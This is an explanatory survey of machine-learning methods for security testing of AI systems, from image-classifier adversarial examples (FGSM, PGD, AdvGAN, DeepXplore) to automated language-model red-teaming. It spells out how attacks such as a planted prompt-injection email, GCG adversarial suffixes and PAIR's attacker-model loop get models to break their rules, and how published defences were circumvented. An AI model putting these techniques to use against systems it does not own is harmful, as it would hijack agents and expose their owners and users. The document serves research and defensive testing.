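# Machine learning for security testing of AI systems: building benchmarks and generating tests

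## What security testing of an AI system involves

Security testing of an AI system means attacking it with its owner's consent to find out whether an adversary could make it break its rules, leak data or take unauthorised actions. The system being tested, called the target, may be an image classifier, a chatbot, or an agent, which is a model that acts through tools such as email, a browser or a code terminal. Testing by hand is slow because someone has to think up the attacks, write them, run them and read the results. Machine learning now automates part of each step, and models often write the attacks on other models and judge the results.

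Security testing differs from other testing because it considers an adversary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), excludes plain inaccuracy. For example, a chatbot has a security problem if a stranger can get a customer's phone number from it by phrasing the request cleverly, whereas getting a date wrong is a quality problem. *AI security testing*, a guide from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, makes a similar distinction. It also distinguishes AI security testing from conventional penetration testing, which targets the databases and networks around the model.

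A test of ability or accuracy samples the kind of inputs the system will normally meet and averages the results. Attackers choose their inputs, so they can exploit a failure that is too rare to noticeably change an accuracy score. Security testers also need some ordinary inputs to check that the system is still useful, because a system that refused everything would withstand every attack.

### How it differs from testing ordinary software

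In software testing, a "test oracle" is whatever determines whether a test has passed or failed. For a payroll program, the contract and the tax tables determine the correct figure, which the program must produce every time. A learned model has no such full specification, because its behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from written rules. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a column in the magazine *IEEE Computer*, lists four properties that make software built on language models hard to test: open-ended outputs, several valid answers to one input, sensitivity to context, and non-determinism.

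Non-determinism has the most direct effect on how testers count results. A language model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text and usually draws from them at random, so it can refuse a prompt once and answer the same prompt the next time. Even when the model always takes the most likely fragment, outputs can differ because of hardware and implementation details, according to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026). *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness as "distributional rather than point-valued". One clean run proves little, so OWASP asks testers of agents to report rates instead of a single pass or fail.

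The input space is also too large to list, so testers can only sample or search it. A chatbot accepts any text, and an image classifier accepts any image. Changes too small for a person to see can flip a classifier's answer. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) adds that a response depends on the current input, the dialogue so far, the state of the system and outside knowledge.

Security testers have one advantage over quality testers, because they only have to recognise a forbidden result and don't need to know the right answer. Some forbidden results leave clear evidence, such as money missing from an account. If the forbidden result is a piece of advice, a person or, increasingly, a language model has to read and judge it. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews research on language models that write or act as oracles for software. In just over half of the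 studies, the verdict was not based on a specification. The method can therefore work where no specification exists, but it leaves little to point to when someone disputes the verdict.

### One test, from threat model to verdict

A test has a threat model, an input, a target and a grader. The threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The grader is the program, classifier or language model that determines whether the attack succeeded. A test case consists of an input or scenario and the rule for what counts as a failure of the target.

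A hypothetical company might want to know whether an outsider could steer its email assistant. In its threat model, the attacker wants the assistant to send a message to an address outside the company. The attacker knows the company uses an email assistant but has not seen its instructions or the model behind it, and can act only by emailing an employee.

To create the input, the tester fills a simulated inbox with a dozen ordinary messages and adds one containing an instruction for the assistant, not the employee, to send a short greeting to a test address. The employee asks the assistant for a summary of the morning's mail. The target is the whole assistant, including the filters the company uses daily, because OWASP advises testers to attack the system in its production configuration rather than the bare model.

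After the run, a short program checks the simulated outbox for the greeting. If the greeting is there, the run counts as a failure, even if the assistant also wrote a good summary. A grader that read only the summary would miss this failure. The tester repeats the run ten times and finds the greeting in three of them, a rate of 30%. The severity of the failure is a separate judgement, because the greeting is harmless but the assistant could send out a confidential file in the same way.

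Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the threat model as a triple (*s*, *D*, *C*), where *s* is the true criterion of success, *D* is a probability distribution over the goals an attacker might have, and *C* is the set of conditions, such as the attacker's access and resources. For the email assistant, *s* is whether the assistant sent a message it should not have sent, *D* covers everything an outsider might want sent, and *C* limits the attacker to one email and no inside knowledge. The tester uses a grader instead of *s* and a finite list of scenarios instead of *D*, so the measured rate reflects the risk the company is worried about only as far as both are good substitutes.

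### The vocabulary of attacks

The planted email is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions it should not. Such attacks are possible because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents it has fetched as one run of text, with no dependable boundary between the parts that carry authority and the rest. An injection is direct if the user supplies the text and indirect if the text sits in content the model reads, such as the email. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses "agent hijacking" for indirect injection that leads an agent into unintended, harmful actions.

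A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer has told it to refuse. The term overlaps with prompt injection, and papers use the two inconsistently. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, separates them by aim: a jailbreak gets past safety rules, while an injection diverts the model from its intended task.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's architecture, its parameters and perhaps its training data. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. Gray-box access falls between the two. Few outsiders have white-box access to a commercial model, but testing with it shows how a system holds up in the worst case, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

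A static test uses an input fixed before the target was chosen. An adaptive test revises its input in response to the target's behaviour. (Some authors, including Vassilev and colleagues, use "adaptive" in a closely related sense, for an attack that takes account of the defences in place.) Static tests can greatly understate how vulnerable a system is. When CAISI tested agents running on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers then developed new attacks for that model on one set of tasks and tried them on held-out tasks, where the best succeeded 81% of the time.

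### The dispute over "red teaming"

In its narrow sense, red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. It is automated when a program or a model carries out the attacks. By the 1960s the US military was using "red team" for a group that played the role of the Soviet Union, and computer security later adopted the term. Its meaning is now much broader in AI. A 2023 US executive order defined it as a structured effort to find flaws, a definition that covers discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour as well as attacks.

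In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six publicly described exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreement on what red teaming is. The exercises differed in their threat models (where they had one), in who did the testing and with what access, and in how much the organisers disclosed afterwards. All six exposed risky behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. They argue that presenting such loosely defined red teaming as an answer to every risk would "verge on security theater".

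They acknowledge that in every case red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and that companies may do more in private than they publish. But they argue that little can be concluded from the bare statement "we red-teamed the model", and the evidence they collected supports this. They propose a set of questions to settle before, during and after an exercise, starting with which version of the model is under test and what would count as success.

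### The two stages, and where models take over

The first stage is building a benchmark, a collection of test cases with a common scoring rule. People have to choose the attack goals, write a scenario for each, construct a simulated inbox or bank if the target is an agent, and check that each supposed failure is real. That last step is easy to neglect. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that a published benchmark had filed under forbidden political activities. They found that answering one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

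Language models can do much of the writing at this stage. They can draft scenarios from a list of risks, reword them, fill a test inbox with believable mail and propose the rule that scores each case. Choosing the threat model is harder to delegate to a model because it depends on what the system's owner has to lose.

The other stage, generating test cases, means finding inputs that make the target fail at a given goal. Lin and colleagues describe automated versions as a search with three components: a space of possible inputs, a goal for the search, and an operation that turns one candidate into the next. A human tester does this by trying something, reading the reply and trying again. An attacker model, which writes or revises inputs to make the target fail, can take the tester's place and use a grader's scores to choose which candidates to keep. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 papers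 by method, and the largest group, with 42 papers, added AI to manual testing, typically to write test cases or to find errors in another model's output.

The division between building a benchmark and generating tests depends on the type of test. A static benchmark stores finished inputs, whereas an adaptive one may store only goals, environments and graders, and use a generator to produce new inputs for each target. Grading is part of both stages because the benchmark sets the grading rule and the generator uses it to guide what it produces. A model used as a grader also introduces its own errors. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report from a European standards body, has a separate heading for graders. According to a summary by KIOS, a research centre at the University of Cyprus, the report covers testing approaches, security test oracles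 (graders) and adequacy criteria, which concern how much of the system the tests must cover.

### Attack success rates and the number of attempts

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or scenarios in which the target fails. ASR@k counts a scenario if any of k attempts succeeds. For n scenarios,

ASR@k = (number of scenarios with at least one success in k attempts) / n.

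If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 2% chance per attempt, the probability that 50 attempts all fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the probability of at least one success is about 64%. Two testers could therefore correctly report success rates of 2% and 64% for the same attack on the same target, if one measures success per attempt and the other measures success within 50 attempts.

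Some published comparisons of attack methods have given one method more tries than another. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which a method that varies a model's sampling settings scored 89%, while a method that searches for a string to append to the request scored 31%. The first score counted the best of 392 responses per request, and the second counted a single response. Over 392 tries, a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success.

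Sampling more responses to each request can raise the measured success rate even without an attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 2-7B, a small open model, on 50 harmful requests in their original wording. With one response per request, a grader that scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted no successes. With 100 responses per request, it counted a success for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand gave about 42%. The paper also compares two jailbreak methods on Vicuna-7B, another small model. Under the original settings, the first method had a success rate of 64% and the second 32%. After a change in the number of allowed attempts, the first had 16% and the second 66%. That change also gave the first method fewer starting points, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

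A success rate should therefore be reported with its k, but the formula does not reliably convert a rate at one k to a rate at another, because real attempts are neither equally likely to succeed nor independent. Imagine 100 scenarios with an average success rate of 2% per attempt. If each scenario has a 2% chance, ASR@50 is about 64%. If two scenarios always succeed and the other 98 never do, ASR@50 is only 2%. For a given average, unequal odds always make ASR@k lower than the formula's value. CAISI's figures for five hijacking tasks show a similar pattern. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25, whereas equal and independent odds of 57% would have given practically 100%.

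Dependence between attempts can raise or lower an attacker's overall chance of success. An attacker who learns from each refusal has better odds on the fiftieth try than on the first. But near copies of one bad idea tend to fail together, and a system owner who notices the first few may close the account. The number of attempts to test, k, should therefore come from the threat model. It should be small if the attacker is an outsider who gets one chance to slip an email past a watchful company. At the other extreme, CAISI reports on a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models.

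## Generated tests for image classifiers, 2013 to 2020

Machine-generated attacks on deep neural networks, which are models made of many layers of simple computing units, began with image classifiers. An image is a list of numbers, so a program can change each number slightly and measure how the classifier's output changes. Images also provide an easy test oracle, which is a way to check whether an output is correct. A photo of a bus still shows a bus after changes too small to see, so if the classifier's answer changes, it has made an error, and nobody has to label the new image by hand.

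### Adversarial examples and the fast gradient sign method

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" for images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Given an image x and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change r that makes the classifier assign that label to x + r. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimiser. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

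Random noise is far less effective than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the classifier got every adversarial image wrong. It still got about half the digits right when random noise about 16 times as strong made them hard for people to read. Some adversarial examples also worked on networks other than the one they were made for. Among six MNIST models, error rates on examples made for another model ranged from 2% to 87%. An attacker without access to a target can therefore sometimes develop the attack on a substitute model.

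Running an optimiser for every image was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL)

- x is the original image as a list of pixel values, and x' is the altered image.
- L is the loss, a number that measures how far the classifier's output is from the correct label. Training lowers the loss, and the attack raises it.
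- ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.
- sign keeps only the direction, +1 for brighter and −1 for darker.
- ε is the size of the step, and therefore the most that any pixel can change.

The attack uses a gradient similar to the one used in training, but it adjusts the image instead of the network's weights. The tester needs white-box access to compute this gradient.

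Goodfellow and his co-authors attributed the method's success to networks behaving almost linearly. In a purely linear model, the output is a weighted sum of the pixels. If the n weights have average size m, changing each pixel by ε moves the output by εmn, because the method chooses every change to move the output in the same direction. For a 784-pixel digit with all weights of size 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the output moves by 3.9. Random changes of the same size to each pixel would mostly cancel out, typically moving the output by about 0.14.

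With ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a simple MNIST classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, and a stronger network misclassified 89.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues then mixed such examples into the training data, a defence known as adversarial training. For the stronger type of network, this reduced the error rate on new adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its average confidence in the remaining wrong answers was still 81.4%. A later attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps instead of one and keeps the image within the permitted distance of the original after each step. PGD became the usual way to test defences.

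### AdvGAN: training a network to produce the attacks

PGD starts a new search for every image. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, trained a second network to produce the changes directly. Their system, AdvGAN, is an early attacker model. It adapts the generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make images that a discriminator cannot tell from real ones. AdvGAN's generator G takes an image x and outputs a change G(x). The discriminator judges whether x + G(x) looks real, and the target classifies it. The training objective has three parts:

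L = L_adv + α·L_GAN + β·L_hinge

L_adv is low when the target gives the altered image the label the attacker wants. L_GAN pushes the generator towards images that the discriminator classifies as real. L_hinge penalises changes whose overall size exceeds a chosen bound, and α and β set the relative weights. On MNIST, the full objective gave a success rate of 98.3%, compared with 91.1% without the discriminator.

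Once trained, the generator can produce examples without access to the target model. It produced 1,000 examples in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for the fast gradient sign method and more than three hours for an optimisation attack. These times exclude training the generator.

For black-box attacks, Xiao's team trained a local model to copy the target's outputs, then trained the generator against that copy. When the team trained the copy only once, on ordinary images, the attacks succeeded 10.3% and 13.3% of the time on two classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos. The rates rose to 78.5% and 81.8% when the team kept querying the target with the generator's latest outputs and updating the copy.

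AdvGAN's results against defences are weaker than the paper's summary might suggest. Across 15 combinations of model and adversarial training, its success rate ranged from 5.6% to about 29%, and it beat both rival attacks in 14 of them. These tests assumed a weak attacker, who did not know that the target had a defence. AdvGAN also came first in a public black-box challenge on a defended MNIST model, but the model kept an accuracy of 92.76%, so the attack fooled it only about 7% of the time.

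### DeepXplore and neuron coverage

Software engineers were concerned instead with how much of a system the tests exercised. For ordinary programs, they often measure code coverage, the share of the code that runs during testing. That measure is nearly useless for a neural network, which runs much the same code on every input. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that ten random inputs reached 100% code coverage on every network they tested.

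They proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, and it counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input. For a set of tests T and a set of neurons N,

neuron coverage = (number of neurons in N with output above t for some x in T) / |N|.

If five of eight neurons pass the threshold during testing, coverage is 62.5%.

DeepXplore also needed an oracle, because it allowed visible changes such as different lighting or a black rectangle over part of the picture. It used several networks trained for the same job as a cross-check. Starting from an input that they all label c, it selects one network j and one neuron n that no test has yet activated. It then changes the input step by step to increase

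Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁·F_j(x)[c] + λ₂·f_n(x),

where F_k(x)[c] is network k's probability for label c and f_n(x) is the neuron's output. The first two terms keep the other networks on label c and push network j off it. The last term raises coverage, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. The program saves the input as a test case when the networks disagree.

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets covering digits, photos, driving, PDF malware and Android malware. From 2,000 starting inputs per network, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements between networks. In one driving scene, darkening the image slightly changed a network's decision from a correct left turn to a right turn into the guardrail. For the Android malware detectors, every starting input led to a disagreement, even though DeepXplore could only add entries to an app's manifest (the file that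 lists its permissions and components), not change its code.

Disagreement between networks is an imperfect oracle because it shows that at least one network is wrong but not which one, and it misses any mistake they all share. The evidence for the coverage term was also weak. In three MNIST runs, adding the term raised coverage by one or two percentage points and moved the images further from their starting points, which the paper presented as a sign of diversity, but the number of disagreements fell in all three runs.

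### TensorFuzz

Fuzzing is an older way of testing software, in which a program feeds another program large numbers of randomly altered inputs. In coverage-guided fuzzing, the fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and alters it further. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, carried this loop over to neural networks. They rejected neuron coverage as too easy to satisfy, citing an earlier finding that 25 random MNIST images were enough to bring it close to 100%. (Pei's team had reported 58% to 84% for the entire MNIST test set on their networks, with a stricter threshold, so the figure depends heavily on the settings.)

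For each input, TensorFuzz records a list of the network's internal values, often just those in the last layer or the one before it. If the list is further than a set distance from every list already recorded, the input counts as new coverage and joins the pool of inputs to be changed again. A separate rule, the objective function, checks whether the input caused the failure the tester is looking for. Because the changes are random, the method can look for failures even when there is no useful gradient to guide the search.

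Odena and Goodfellow compared it with random search in three experiments:

- They trained a digit classifier with deliberately unsafe arithmetic. The fuzzer found an input that produced an invalid number in all ten runs. Random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples.
- They compared a classifier with a copy that stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images. The fuzzer found disagreements near 70% of the images it tried, and random search found no new ones with the same number of changes.
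- They fuzzed a small language model trained on Shakespeare for 24 hours, looking for ten forbidden words. The fuzzer got the model to produce six, and random search one. Both got it to repeat words.

These demonstrations were small, and one used a planted bug, but they show that a search guided by the network's internal state can outperform blind search.

### Does neuron coverage find faults?

Odena and Goodfellow had objected that neuron coverage was too easy to reach, and later critics argued that it measured the wrong thing. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggested that the adversarial search used to produce the inputs was more likely than high coverage to explain the faults found.

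Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger check in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They extended two standard attacks with a term that encouraged more neurons to activate, and generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks. They measured fault-finding by the attacks' success rate. Of 64 correlations between coverage and success rate, only two were strongly positive and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images, with a negative correlation between coverage and naturalness in 44 of 64 results.

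Harel-Canada and colleagues warned against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, but they did not conclude that it is useless. Their measure of a fault was also narrow, because a test suite can be valuable for finding ordinary mistakes that no attack would produce. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which replicated a separate study by Yan and colleagues, confirmed that coverage-driven tests were less effective than gradient-based ones. However, some of the defects that coverage-driven tests exposed survived retraining on gradient-based examples, which is a reason to keep both kinds of test.

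*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes finer measures of coverage that other researchers developed, including one that divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) measures the variety of the test inputs instead. Later work on language models counted how many attack techniques the tests covered.

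Coverage criteria remain unsettled in 2026. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) showed that the value of a leading criterion from 2023, which measures how widely neuron outputs spread, can fall when testers add tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although no test was removed. Kim and colleagues also argue that coverage and fault-finding are different properties, because a suite consisting only of attacks may find many faults and leave most normal behaviour untested.

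### Defences that passed fixed tests

While test generators improved, other researchers published defences, usually with results showing that known attacks failed against them. These papers follow Vassilev and colleagues in calling an attack "adaptive" if it is designed to beat a particular defence. PGD adjusts each image to the target, but an off-the-shelf PGD attack can still fail against a defence that disrupts its search.

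Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that the gradient was missing, random or numerically unusable, for example because each image first passed through a clean-up step with no useful derivative. This hindered attacks that follow the gradient but did not remove the adversarial examples. The researchers used a smooth approximation of such steps when computing gradients, and averaged over any randomness. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Under attack, five of the seven kept 5% accuracy or less, while a network defended by adversarial training, which did not obfuscate gradients, kept 47%.

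Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that attacks are failing because the test is flawed, not because the defence works. One is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, since the white-box attacker has strictly more information. Another is an attack that sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of its changes, since it could replace the image entirely.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen such defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them with techniques that were already well known. Many of the teams that developed these defences had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

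One of the thirteen defences kept only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image altered which outputs were kept, so the loss changed abruptly and its gradient was useless beyond a very short distance. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a claimed accuracy of 50.0% under attack. Tramèr's team averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step, which reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Another defence, a detector with a claimed detection rate of 71.4%, detected none of the final attack's examples.

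Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. The same problem later arose with defences for language models.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A good automatic test can catch many weak defences, even if the best attack needs a person. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack for this purpose in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD that need no tuning, FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so can work where a defence has hidden them. Because the settings are fixed, a defence's developers can't choose a weak version of the attack, even by accident.

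AutoAttack counts an image as safe only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 40% of images. The classifier's accuracy is 60% against either attack alone, but only 20% against both if they succeed on entirely different images.

*RobustBench* (2020) built a public leaderboard on this test. By 2022 it covered more than 120 defence models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the lowest accuracy found by any known attack. A fixed set of attacks can miss a defence's weaknesses, so the leaderboard can record a lower accuracy if someone designs a better attack for a particular model.

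RobustBench was still the most widely used benchmark of its kind in July 2026, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), which adds the undefended models that RobustBench's leaderboard leaves out. Compared with these, robust models are still substantially less accurate on normal images. Adversarial training has held up better than most defences, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it scales poorly to large models and does not carry over from one threat model to another.

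## Language models begin to write the tests, 2022 to 2024

Text has no equivalent of the invisible changes testers can make to photos, because swapping one word can alter the meaning of a request. A chatbot's reply is also open-ended, so a tester cannot simply compare it with a label. Language models helped with both problems, because one model can write many fluent test questions and another can assess the replies.

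Between 2022 and 2024, researchers developed several test generators from this idea, and some are still in use. The success rates below are for chatbots released up to 2024, which developers have since replaced or retrained, so the rates do not show how current models would perform.

### A language model writes the questions

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Their method is a loop with three stages:

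1. A generator, itself a language model, writes a test question.
2. The target replies.
3. A classifier reads the question and the reply and estimates the probability r that the reply is offensive.

The generator was also Gopher, given a different instruction. The classifier was a smaller version of Gopher that the team fine-tuned on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, in which paid people try to provoke chatbots. The loop needs only the target's replies, so it works with black-box access. A tester can replace the classifier with another check, such as a short program that looks for US Social Security numbers.

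The team compared four ways of generating questions:

- In zero-shot generation, the model gets a one-line instruction and no examples. The team collected half a million distinct questions this way, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.
- In few-shot generation, the instruction also includes five of the earlier questions as examples. The team drew these at random with weights proportional to e^(r/T), where T = 0.1. A question with r = 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be drawn as one with r = 0.1.
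- In supervised learning, the team trained the generator further on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies. They stopped after one pass through the data to preserve variety.
- In reinforcement learning, the generator writes a question, receives a reward that depends on the target's reply, and becomes more likely to write questions that earn high rewards. The reward was −log(1 − r), which is 0.69 for r = 0.5 and 4.61 for r = 0.99.

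A generator trained only for reward can settle on one successful question and repeat it. To discourage this, Perez and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = α·(KL penalty) + (1 − α)·(reinforcement learning loss)

The KL penalty (short for Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the generator's next-word probabilities have moved from those it started with. A smaller α allows it to move further. For comparison with the human-written dataset, which contains 2,598 opening questions, the team evaluated the same number from each method:

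| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
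| Paid people | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

Variety, shown in the last column, falls as the success rate rises. At α = 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the generator had learned that asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it often worked. This is mode collapse, in which a trained generator repeats a few outputs that earn reward. Because the 42% success rate came mostly from one kind of question, a developer can learn little from it about the target's other weaknesses. The zero-shot questions may be more useful for finding a range of faults. Mode collapse was also a problem for later attackers trained by reinforcement learning.

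With α = 0.4, the generator roughly matched people on both success and variety, but people relied much more on questions that were themselves offensive. They also found different failures. Of the 100 phrases that most strongly signalled an offensive reply from the chatbot, 37 did not appear in the human dataset.

With thousands of failures to study, Perez and colleagues could look for causes. They grouped the failed questions by wording and found that the chatbot often went along with a questionable premise. They also traced one offensive joke to the training data, where it appeared 546 times.

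The same method found other harms. Among the half million zero-shot replies, 1,709 repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training data. The team then generated 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, and 3,206 replies contained one. Some of the numbers belonged to real people or helplines. Offensive replies also became more frequent as an adversarial dialogue went on, which a test of single questions would miss.

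The method's main weakness is its dependence on the classifier, which labelled 84.5% of utterances correctly on the human dataset. Errors matter more when real failures are rare. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, half a million replies would produce nearly 5,000 false alarms, more than a quarter of the failures the team counted. Perez and colleagues advised using an unreliable classifier only to suggest candidates for further checking. The generator's biases also make some topics rare in its questions, so a run without failures is evidence only about the kinds of question it tends to write.

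In the same year, Anthropic released 38,961 attacks by its human red teamers, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of a model's replies, were harder to attack the larger they were, while the other types of model showed no such trend. As RLHF spread, ordinary questions became less likely to expose a failure.

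In 2023, researchers therefore switched to taking a harmful request that the target would refuse and searching for a wording it would answer. Their methods differ mainly in how they choose the next wording to try.

### Searching with gradients: GCG

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method most similar to the image attacks. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and searches for text to add after it. The search needs white-box access because it uses the target model's gradients.

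GCG does not score the harmfulness of the full answer. There are many possible answers to a request, and the search needs a score that it can compute quickly. It uses the probability that the target will begin by agreeing to the request, on the theory that a model that has started to comply will usually continue. For an input x and an agreeing opening y, the loss is

L(x) = −log p(y | x).

If the target gives the opening a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6. At 50% it is 0.69.

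Pixels can change by tiny amounts, but text consists of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to make a shortlist. In the main experiments, the added string had 20 tokens, and each step worked as follows:

1. For each of the 20 positions, the gradient gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change with every possible replacement token. The program lists the 256 most promising, for a total of 5,120 possible swaps.
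2. It picks 512 swaps at random and computes the actual loss for each.
3. It makes the swap with the lowest loss and discards the rest.

GCG keeps only the current string between steps. Over 500 steps, it evaluates about 256,000 candidates. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, mainly differs by choosing a single position before trying replacements, but this small difference had a large effect. Zou and colleagues used each method to find one string that would work for 25 requests, then tried it on 100 new requests. On Llama 2-7B, GCG's string succeeded on 84% of them and AutoPrompt's on 35%.

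The strings also worked on some models whose internals the researchers could not see. The researchers optimised strings on four open models, two versions each of Vicuna and Guanaco, and tested them on commercial chatbots with 388 other requests. The string optimised on all four succeeded 47.4% of the time on GPT-3.5, 29.1% on GPT-4 and 1.8% on Claude 2. When the researchers tried several strings in turn and counted any success, the rates rose to 86.6%, 46.9% and 2.1%. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which may explain why the attack transferred better to OpenAI's models. Beyond a certain point, further optimisation made the string more effective on the open models but less effective on others, a sign of overfitting.

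GCG's strings usually look like gibberish, which makes them easy to detect. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how improbable a text is and blocks any text that is too improbable. In later tests by the developers of PAIR, a rival method, such a filter reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna-13B from 56% to 3%. They had generated the strings against the undefended model, so the result does not show how well the filter would stop an attack designed to evade it.

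An agreeing opening is also an imperfect stand-in for a harmful answer, because a model can agree at first and then change the subject. In separate tests on Vicuna-7B, GCG produced answers without the usual refusal phrases for 97% of requests, but a language model that read the answers counted only 87.5% as successes.

### Attacker models that read the replies: PAIR and TAP

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, handed the human tester's trial and error to an attacker model. Their method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), needs only black-box access and uses three models:

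1. An attacker model receives the goal and writes a prompt, along with a short assessment of how to improve on earlier attempts.
2. The target answers the prompt without seeing any of the earlier ones.
3. A grader reads the prompt and the answer and gives a verdict of success or failure.
4. If the attempt failed, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, and writes a new prompt.

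Each such conversation is called a stream, and PAIR keeps the stream's full history between rounds. The main experiments used 30 streams of at most three rounds each, so PAIR sent the target at most 90 queries per request. A successful attack on Vicuna took an average of 34 seconds and cost about three cents, whereas GCG took 1.8 hours on a specialised graphics processor.

PAIR's success rate on 100 harmful requests was 88% against Vicuna-13B, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. It was only 4% against Llama 2-7B, 3% against an early Claude model and 0% against Claude 2.1. Chao and colleagues attributed these low rates to the Llama and Claude models' extensive safety training.

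They report query counts only for successful attacks, which makes the method look cheaper than it is. Successes on GPT-4 took 23.7 queries on average. If each of the 52 failures used all 90 queries, the total cost per success was

(48 × 23.7 + 52 × 90) / 48 ≈ 121 queries.

This is still far below the cost of GCG.

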